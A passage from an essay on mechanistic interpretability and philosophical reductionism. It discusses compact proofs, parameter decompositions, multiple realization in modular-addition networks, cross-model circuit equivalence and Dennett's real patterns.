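| Also approximate attention cheaply | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column estimates how many free parameters a description of the network's behaviour would still need, given the structure that the proof assumes. Checking simplified sequences lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points and takes about four million times fewer operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy, and the shortness of the proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity.

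A false explanation can only produce a weak bound, not a false theorem, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The truth of the theorem therefore depends only on the weights and arithmetic, and anyone with enough computing power could prove a tighter bound by brute force. As a reductionist would expect, the explanation adds nothing to what can be proved from the weights, but people who have the weights still want it because it shortens the proof.

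Later work used proofs to compare explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how networks do this task. Using their own account, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time that brute force takes. They could not derive a useful bound from the earlier accounts. This is evidence against those accounts, but its strength depends on how hard Wu and colleagues tried to build proofs from them.

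Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled a gap in the explanation of networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew what the neurons in the MLP jointly compute, because they had run all 3,481 inputs, but not how. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, so that the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

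$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. With this formula, the researchers could bound the MLP's error by examining its weights, without running it on every input.

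### Small errors that accumulate

None of these proofs concerns a large language model, and the main obstacle is noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated the whole attention calculation by a rank-one matrix, the error was small. When they instead approximated each matrix in it separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

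*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a simple formula for how this happens across layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct several layers at once. If an approximation is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ after one layer, the next layer can magnify a difference by at most $K$, and the approximation adds a new error of at most $\delta$, then

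$$\varepsilon_l\le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta$$

With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error bound grows from 0.01 after the first layer to 10.23 after the tenth. The actual error may stay close to 0.01 because errors in different directions partly cancel, but nobody can use the cancellation in a proof without explaining it.

Much of $\delta$ comes from features that interact within a neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the feature contributions to a typical neuron. When interactions were penalised during training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not yet for the whole model.

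Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, met a similar limit when they applied formal verification to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which imitate an MLP. They measured how much these replacements can deviate from the model when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers. Looser proofs explain only part of that growth, because a search for bad cases also found larger gaps there. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in its objective cut the proved upper bound on its error by about 90%. But their verifier cannot follow a sentence through the whole model, so they had to treat each layer separately.

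If the bound derived from an explanation is too loose to be useful, that does not show the explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise does not build up in a network. If so, an explanation could be correct and useful without ever supporting a compact proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

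### Are the components just weights?

The components in a parameter decomposition are made of the same kind of numbers as the weights, and they can add up to the weights exactly. An exact sum is easy to get, since anyone can choose $P_1$ at random and set $P_2=W-P_1$. Bushnaq and colleagues guarantee exactness in much the same way, by adding a leftover component that contains whatever the others miss. The choice of components makes a decomposition informative, and that choice depends on a measure of simplicity and on how the network behaves on data.

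The matrix from the earlier example shows how much the data matter. It also has this decomposition:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output | Components used, original split | Components used, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (6, 4) | 2 | 1 |
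| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 2 | 1 |

All four components have rank one, and both sums are exact. The original split uses fewer components per input if the data consist of the first two inputs, and the new split does if they consist of the last two. The weights are identical in both cases, so the weights alone cannot determine which components are the mechanisms. Braun and colleagues define minimality over the network's training data and note that the components do not account for any direction in which the data produce no activations.

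Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone could invent a separate component for every training example, choose it to give the right output on that example, and put everything else into a leftover component. The sum would be exact, and each input would use just one component. But the result would be a lookup table, with no information about how the network works or what it does on new inputs. Their test excludes such tables because the invented components interfere with one another when some of them remain switched on. However, the test varies which components shrink without varying the input texts, so passing it on the training data doesn't guarantee that the same components will be enough on other texts.

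The measure of simplicity is also a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a component's computation is, and that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They also concede that calling the components the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks beyond toy models have true mechanisms.

A reductionist can reasonably reply that the training data are not an arbitrary choice, since they shaped the weights. And because the components are weights, an analyst can run them on any new input, and their full sum will still reproduce the network exactly. Only the claim that a particular few components are enough can fail, and the analyst can test that by deleting the rest. Sparse autoencoders offer no such guarantee, because even their full set of features may give a poor reconstruction on new inputs.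 Weight-based descriptions therefore have an advantage when inputs change, but it belongs only to the complete sum, which is as long as the network itself, while the short description still depends on the data.

Compact proofs depend on data in a different way. The proofs about the largest of four numbers cover every possible sequence, not just a sample. But they bound average accuracy, and Gross and colleagues weighted every sequence equally. Their evidence that the network copies the right number holds for numbers above about 7. Sequences of only smaller numbers make up about 0.01% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. The overall bound of 95.3% would therefore guarantee nothing for a user who entered only small numbers. Someone could prove a new bound for that user's inputs, but would first have to specify them. Ladner and Althoff likewise had to decide which synonyms to allow.

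One could also try to read a network's purpose from its weights alone. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game the network plays, given a prompt that labelled the input channels. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, without class names or any way to run them. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, Claude found that the output weights separate four classes from the other six, which is the division between vehicles and animals.

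Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions without changing the network's computation. Claude still found that the four vehicle outputs belong together, but it named them by the dataset's usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird". It also described a network trained on satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. These are mostly single runs of one model, so they are weak evidence of what a better reader could extract. A better reader might work out that the mislabelled output responds to the shapes of aeroplanes, but only if it already knew what aeroplanes look like.

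## Different weights, same algorithm

Parameter decompositions and compact proofs each deal with the weights of one network, but some interpretability findings cover many networks, such as the claim that networks with different weights share an algorithm for modular addition. Such a claim may seem impossible to reduce to weights, because we can't learn about the other networks from one network's weights. Philosophers have debated arguments of this kind since the 1960s. They call it multiple realization when different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property.

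### Pain, pegs and special sciences

The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967, against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mental states, such as pain, can occur in physically different kinds of system.
2. If a mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
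3. Therefore, some mental states are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Putnam supported the first premise by pointing to the range of animals that seem to feel pain, from mammals to octopuses. But the conclusion is only about identity, so physics might still explain each individual pain.

In 1975 Putnam also discussed a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side. It passes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. He argued that the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a description of every atom in the peg and board would add only irrelevant detail.

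Jerry Fodor extended the argument to laws in "special sciences" such as psychology and economics. Suppose that a special science has the law "if P then Q", that the physical states $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the possible realizations of P, and that $B_1,\dots,B_n$ are those of Q. A reductionist can derive the law as follows:

$$A_i\rightarrow B_i\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad P\leftrightarrow(A_1\text{ or}\dots\text{or }A_n),\qquad Q\leftrightarrow(B_1\text{ or}\dots\text{or }B_n)$$

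Together these imply that if P then Q. Fodor accepts that every event is physical and that each statement $A_i\rightarrow B_i$ is a law. But the long "or" lists would not be natural kinds in any physical science, so for Fodor the statements containing them are not laws, and the derivation does not explain why "if P then Q" is a law.

Jaegwon Kim used the same lists against the special sciences. He held that causal powers define scientific kinds, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states differ in their powers, "pain" covers several kinds and is not itself a proper scientific kind. Kim therefore expected local reductions, such as one for human pain and another for octopus pain. Temperature is a precedent from physics. It is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma, yet the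 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls its reduction a textbook case. A follower of Kim could give a separate reduction for each network architecture, or even for each trained network.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, disputes the claim that lower-level explanations are worse. The colour of Putnam's peg is irrelevant because it doesn't affect whether the peg fits. The atoms do affect this, so describing them explains the result, even if in more detail than most people want. Sober also sees no reason why a derivation should fail to explain a law merely because it contains the word "or".

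Sober's best example is smoking. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, $A_1$ or $A_2$. The probability of cancer (Q) given smoking (P) is then a weighted average:

$$\Pr(Q\mid P)=\Pr(Q\mid A_1)\Pr(A_1\mid P)+\Pr(Q\mid A_2)\Pr(A_2\mid P)$$

If $A_1$ gives a 30% risk, $A_2$ gives 10%, and half of smokers inhale each, the average risk is 20%, which is wrong for every smoker. Here, knowing which chemical someone inhaled explains more than knowing only that they smoked. Sober concludes that general explanations have breadth and detailed ones have depth, and that there is no objective rule for deciding which is better.

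This is a convincing reply to Putnam's stronger claim, because multiple realization alone doesn't show that lower-level explanations are inferior, let alone that they fail. But replacing one realization with another changes the risk of cancer from cigarettes, while rearranging the atoms in a peg of fixed size and rigidity doesn't change which hole it fits. Sober's conclusion doesn't account for this difference.

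### When further detail makes no difference

Stephen Yablo's account of causes captures this difference. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red, and it pecks at a scarlet one. The target's scarlet color caused the peck, but "red" describes the cause better, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too. Yablo calls a cause like red proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail and no more.

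Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, turns the idea into a condition about interventions. Lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they normally influence it but no longer do once an experimenter fixes the higher-level variables. For the pigeon, once the target is red, changing the shade of red makes no difference. This condition is much stronger than multiple realization, which requires only that some different lower-level states share a higher-level value. Conditional irrelevance requires that every lower-level change consistent with that value leave the effect unchanged. Smoking does not meet this condition, because the ingredient still matters once we know that someone smokes.

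Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that proportionality can favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. The most complete cause would then be "a red target, tickling or stimulation". Woodward replies that these are separate variables, which an experimenter can change independently. A blindfold would block the effect of the target but not of the tickling, and merging the variables hides this difference.

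Woodward concludes only that, when conditional irrelevance holds, the higher-level explanation of the effect is no worse than the lower-level one. People may prefer the higher-level explanation because they cannot handle the details, but whether they can safely omit those details depends on the system, not on human limitations. *Autonomy generalised*, a later paper that develops this account, adds that autonomy can be partial, with some lower-level details mattering while others do not.

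Neural networks suit this approach because researchers can change any weight, hold a proposed higher-level variable fixed, and see whether the effect changes.

### Rescaling a neuron

The simplest case needs only one ReLU neuron. Let its incoming weight be $w$ and its outgoing weight $v$. Doubling the first and halving the second leaves its contribution to the output unchanged:

$$\frac{v}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(2wx)=v\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$$

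Any positive factor works in place of 2, and each neuron can have its own factor. So for every ReLU network, there are infinitely many others with different weights that compute the same function. If the product $wv$ and the sign of $w$ stay fixed, changing the individual sizes of $w$ and $v$ does not affect the output.

This is multiple realization only in a trivial sense. Lawrence Shapiro, a critic of the argument from multiple realization, similarly argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two ways of removing a cork, because the metal makes no difference to how they do it.

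The same steering vector can have different effects on two networks that behave identically without steering. For example, rescaling a neuron's weights from $w=v=1$ to $w=2$ and $v=0.5$ leaves the network's unsteered output unchanged, but adding 1 to the neuron's activation then raises the output by 0.5 instead of 1.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network, can make the two networks' outputs differ permanently. On the input $x=1$, both networks output 1. Suppose that one training step raises each weight by 0.1 times the sensitivity of the output to that weight. In the original, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output becomes 1.21. In the twin, the weights become 2.05 and 0.7, and the output becomes about 1.44. Details that don't affect a network's present behaviour can thus affect what it learns next. Two models that share a function, or even a circuit, may no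 longer share it after identical fine-tuning, so researchers have to repeat their interventions on the new weights.

### Adding on a circle

Networks trained on modular addition are a more substantial case. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n-1$, and gives a logit to each candidate answer $c$. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency $f$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi fa/n$, so the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ wind around it $f$ times. The network used between three and eight frequencies. In a simplified form, its logits are

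$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_f\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, whatever the frequency. Researchers call this a Fourier algorithm because it represents numbers by waves. Take $5+4$ modulo 7, where the correct answer is 2:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
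| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer leads its neighbours by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because different wrong answers score high at each frequency.

Many teams have found such circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity and notes that they contradict a general theory of trained classifiers, which predicts that the representations of $n$ answers will spread over $n-1$ dimensions instead of two.

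### Clocks and pizzas

The formula for the logits does not show how a network combines $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues proposed that it adds their angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two representations together. Zhong and colleagues later called this method the "clock" and reported that some networks instead use a "pizza", which takes the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$.

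On a clock face, for example, 3 + 3, 2 + 4 and 0 + 6 all equal 6. The clock method sends all three pairs to the position for 6. The pizza method uses the midpoint of each pair. The midpoint of 3 and 3 is at 3 on the rim, and the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the same direction but slightly closer to the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, which has no direction, so this circle provides no information about the answer and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

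Zhong and colleagues produced the two kinds of network by changing the attention mechanism and found that both circuits could coexist in one network. This looked like substantial multiple realization, since networks trained on the same task and dataset used two different procedures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped all first-layer neurons that share a frequency, rather than examining neurons one at a time, and studied the shape their inputs form across all pairs $(a,b)$. In both "clock" and "pizza" networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza account predicts. They found this even in models Zhong and colleagues had released, and clock and pizza networks were nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks.

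They also have a mathematical argument. If each first-layer neuron receives one wave that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$, its input has the form

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group can represent only the sum of the two positions, which gives a disc. If they vary independently, the group represents both positions separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives a clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

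The study did find tori in networks that receive the representations of $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added together, so it discovered a new difference between networks while ruling out a supposed one.

### From addition to permutations

Researchers have had a similar dispute about other group operations, such as applying one reordering of a list after another. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each element of a group by a matrix and multiply the matrices. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The proposal therefore extends the clock algorithm to other groups.

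Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded instead that the networks use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of group elements. For example, the permutations that move the first item to third place form a coset. A network can identify the answer by finding several cosets that contain it and taking the only element they share. Wu and colleagues tested the two rival accounts with compact proofs and considered both incomplete.

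*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, uses cosets to connect these results. A coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. Modulo 6, for instance, 2 and 5 form a coset because both leave 2 when divided by 3. No useful cosets exist modulo a prime such as 7, so the paper defines an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle for one frequency.

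In the worked sum, the candidates with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2, they are 2, 5 and 6, which are neighbours on that circle because doubling them modulo 7 gives 4, 3 and 5. Only 2 is in both sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, except that each set contains nearby points on a circle instead of numbers with exactly the same remainder.

### How similar is the same?

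Whether two networks do the same thing depends on how finely we describe them. The verdicts for a disc network and a torus network that both answer every sum correctly are:

| What has to match | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every weight | Different |
| The shape formed by first-layer neurons | Different |
| Use of approximate cosets at several frequencies | Same |
| Every answer | Same |

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accuse defenders of multiple realization of exploiting this freedom by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Shapiro argues that if two realizations work in the same way, they are not really different, and if they work differently, little is true of both beyond dull generalizations, such as that all mousetraps catch mice.

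The proposal that these networks use approximate cosets is more specific than the observation that they all add modulo $n$, and McCracken and colleagues tested it. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to lead wrong ones by a good margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and they found logarithmic growth in several architectures. Networks trained modulo 66, which has exact cosets, tended to use the frequencies that produce them. Replacing first-layer neurons with the simple waves that best fit them left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings.

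The replacement experiment is close to a test of Woodward's condition. It suggests that once the waves are fixed, the remaining details of the first-layer neurons are irrelevant to whether the network answers correctly, though they may still be relevant to how confidently it answers. In disc networks, for example, neurons respond less strongly when $a$ and $b$ are far apart, whereas torus networks respond about equally to all pairs. The shared algorithm is thus autonomous with respect to correctness but only partly autonomous with respect to confidence.

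McCracken and colleagues don't know why single-layer networks without trainable representations of the numbers learn about $n/2$ frequencies, while networks with such representations or another layer learn only a handful.

The finding can still be reduced for any one network, since an analyst can check from its weights and activations whether it uses approximate cosets. But claims about "networks trained on modular addition" also cover networks that nobody has trained yet. The weights of those networks can't be derived from the weights of existing ones, so reducing the general claim would also require facts about training. This supports Kim's local reductions more than it supports irreducibility. However, someone with only a separate account of each network would have no reason to expect the next one to be similar.

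### Stability in language models

The best-studied example in language models is indirect-object identification. After "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom threw the ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this. Tigges and colleagues found in the same year that Pythia models of different sizes also share a circuit, but that it differs from GPT-2's. The larger models needed more components to carry out the same procedure.

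Hu and colleagues take these two studies to show that algorithms stay fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carry them out. If so, a description of the algorithm's steps remains true later in training, even if a statement such as "this attention head copies the name" becomes false. However, the difference between the model families limits this conclusion, because it shows that models can perform the same task without sharing a circuit.

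Sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual features may be unstable across independently trained autoencoders, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1). If one autoencoder learned the first pair and another learned the second, they would share the plane but no individual direction, so a label attached to a single direction might no longer apply after retraining.

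### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The circuit studies required researchers to interpret each model before comparing it with another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what that interpretation is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

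The test starts by making variants of each model. It changes or removes components that lie outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then asks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear formula can translate each set of representations into the other. Let $p$ be the fraction of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close. The score, called congruity, is

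$$\text{congruity}=1-|2p-1|$$

If the two models share an interpretation, the other model should be as close as the variant about half the time, so $p$ is near 0.5 and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and produced 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high for networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score can therefore reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

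On indirect-object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier circuit studies. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so a researcher might be able to interpret a large model by studying a small one. However, the published circuits determined which components the test could alter, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

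Rescaling a neuron does not affect the measure of closeness, since a linear formula can undo the rescaling. But the measure would separate a disc from a torus if applied only to the first layer of modular-addition networks. Adding two positions turns a torus into a disc, and no linear formula can recover both positions from their sum. The measure would therefore treat networks that McCracken and colleagues group under one algorithm as different.

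Sun and Toneva accept that the answer depends on the chosen level of abstraction. If the interpretation is the full circuit, only networks with exactly the same weights are equivalent, but if it is just the mapping from inputs to outputs, all circuits with that mapping are equivalent. They argue that a useful definition of equivalence has to fix a level between these extremes, but their method does not determine which level to choose.

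## When a pattern in a network counts as real

One way to choose a level of description is to weigh each description's length against its number of errors. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used this trade-off to argue that beliefs and desires are as real as centres of gravity, even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to them.

### Bar codes and gliders

The philosopher Dennett printed six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on in each row, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, which altered 1% of the dots in the clearest image and 50% in the noisiest, where no bars are visible.

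Anyone can transmit such an image by listing its dots at one bit each, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. A shorter message for the clearest image is "ten black, ten white, and so on, except at these dots". Nine dots are exceptions, and 10 bits are enough to locate each one, so the exceptions take 90 bits. If the noise alters a fraction $p$ of the dots, the best code for the exceptions needs about

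$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]\ \text{bits}$$

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. For example, the bit map of a 900-dot image of black and white bars takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped some of the dots, the image can also be described by giving the bars and specifying which dots were flipped. Specifying the flipped dots takes about 730 bits at 25% noise and the full 900 at 50%, where knowing about the bars saves nothing.

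People often describe a pattern without its exceptions and accept some errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones bets using a simple pattern and is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real.

The Game of Life has patterns of this kind too. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. We can therefore predict, without calculating any cells, that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps. This prediction fails if the glider runs into other live cells, whereas applying the rule to every cell always gives the right result. The glider is real by Dennett's standard even though the cells and their rule determine everything it does, and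 a feature or circuit could be real in the same way.

### Length and error in a small network

Suppose a network receives two digits and should output the last digit of their sum, and it does so for 95 of the 100 possible pairs. Each answer takes 4 bits, so a table of all its answers takes 400 bits. Suppose also that the rule "add and keep the last digit" takes 40 bits in some agreed code. Listing each exception takes 11 bits, 7 for the pair and 4 for the answer.

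| Description | Length in bits | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 400 | 0 |
| Rule | 40 | 5 |
| Rule plus exceptions | 95 | 0 |

If $L$ is a description's length, $E$ its number of errors and $\lambda$ the number of bits we would spend to avoid one error, the best description has the lowest value of

$$L+\lambda E$$

The rule alone is best if $\lambda$ is below 11, and the rule plus exceptions is best above that. The table is never the best here, but it would be better than the rule plus exceptions if there were 33 or more exceptions. The network's answers don't determine $\lambda$, which depends on how much harm an error does.

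Whether the rule compresses the network's behaviour also depends on which inputs are counted. It does so on all 100 pairs, but it may not on a subset of them. Suppose all five exceptions have 9 as their first digit. For the ten pairs that begin with 9, a table and the rule each take 40 bits, but the table makes no errors and the rule gets five pairs wrong.

### Patterns we could do without

Dennett's standard lets in many redundant patterns. In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed accepting only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. Under their definition, a real pattern must support predictions about cases nobody has observed, and it must carry information about some data that no simpler real pattern can reproduce.

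Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, show that a simplified version of this definition counts patterns padded with noise as real. In a 1,200-megabyte dataset made by joining three random 200-megabyte strings and repeating the result, the first string is a real pattern because it occurs twice. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to that string, the padded string still carries information about the dataset. Nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole dataset, so the simplified definition counts it as real too.

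Their solution uses Kolmogorov complexity. $K(D)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data $D$, and $K(D\mid P)$ is the length of the shortest one that can use $P$ as an input. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q)$$

$Q$ is dispensable if $P$ is simpler and contains all the information $Q$ has about the data. For example, a description of a circuit that includes a hundred idle neurons is dispensable, because the same description without them is simpler and equally informative.

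Partial patterns can pass the test. In the digit-adding network, when both inputs are odd, the answer is usually even. Someone who knows the addition rule learns nothing new from this pattern, but the pattern may be simpler than the rule. If so, the rule does not make it dispensable. The result can also depend on the choice of programming language, which can change $K$ by a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for a 600-megabyte string but can be larger than a 40-bit rule.

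### An ideal explanation inside the network

A description can compress a network's activations as well as its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises must have learned some of the structure in its training data. They call the idealised account of how it uses this structure its "ur-explanation". This account describes how the network computes its outputs on some distribution of inputs, in terms of what it has learned to represent.

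Under their definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful to a network, over a distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match.

The network that computes $|x_1-x_2|$ with two neurons shows the difference. One explanation is that the neurons compute $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ and replace negative results with zero, and the network then adds the two. Another is that the network finds the larger and smaller inputs and subtracts. Both give 2 for the input (3, 1). But the neurons' activations are 2 and 0, as the first explanation implies, rather than the 3 and 1 implied by the second, so only the first is explanatorily faithful.

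Because the definition refers to a distribution, an explanation can be faithful on some inputs and wrong on others. If $x_1$ is always at least as large as $x_2$, the explanation that the first neuron computes $x_1-x_2$ and the second is always zero is accurate. On (1, 3), this explanation implies activations of −2 and 0, but the real ones are 0 and 2.

A complete trace of the arithmetic matches every activation, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a score that combines accuracy and simplicity:

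$$\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

$\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ assigns to the observed data, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, a higher score means that the explanation and the corrections it needs are shorter in total, as with the bars and their exceptions. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if its score is at a local maximum, meaning no small edit would raise it. The same data can have several such explanations.

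Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that the ur-explanation is unique. The conflicting accounts of networks trained on group operations are only weak evidence against this, since Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. A stronger objection is that two complete accounts can imply the same activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. We can describe the layer as storing the sum in one neuron and the difference in the other, or as storing $x_1$ along the direction (1, 1) and $x_2$ along (1, −1). Both accounts imply the same activations for every input, such as 4 and 2 for the input (3, 1).

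A defender could look at how later layers use these numbers. If they use only the first neuron, the network uses the sum, which favours the first account. But one later neuron might use the sum and another might use $x_1$, which is the average of the two activations. Matching activations would then give no reason to prefer either account, so establishing uniqueness would require a further principle.

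### Grammar as a real pattern

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2026), Futrell and Mahowald treat notions such as "subject" and "agreement" as real patterns in Dennett's sense. On their view, these notions help us predict the behaviour of both people and language models, even if neither has a built-in component for them.

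Grammar is only one influence on a model's output. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$, 64 times the probability it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single respect. For example, they check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In these tests, GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few cases.

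In one of the commentaries published with the article, Raphaël Millière agrees that grammar is a real pattern but considers the claim too weak, since many statistical regularities also qualify. Linguistic theories have traditionally described algorithms, the steps that build and transform the structure of a sentence. Millière argues that researchers can test whether a model carries out such steps by intervening on its activations. With a complicated enough translation, someone could interpret any network as running any algorithm, so Millière would allow only fairly simple translations and would require the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs.

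In another commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language that people and models produce or in the cognition behind it. They also think the comparison with the Game of Life may work against Futrell and Mahowald's picture. In Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald place a tidy grammar on top of messy circuitry. If language is like Life, formal grammar might be the underlying rules. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Nefdt and Ladyman still accept that language models are good models of some aspects of language, to the extent that they capture its modal structure, which roughly means what is possible or necessary in a language as well as what people have actually said.

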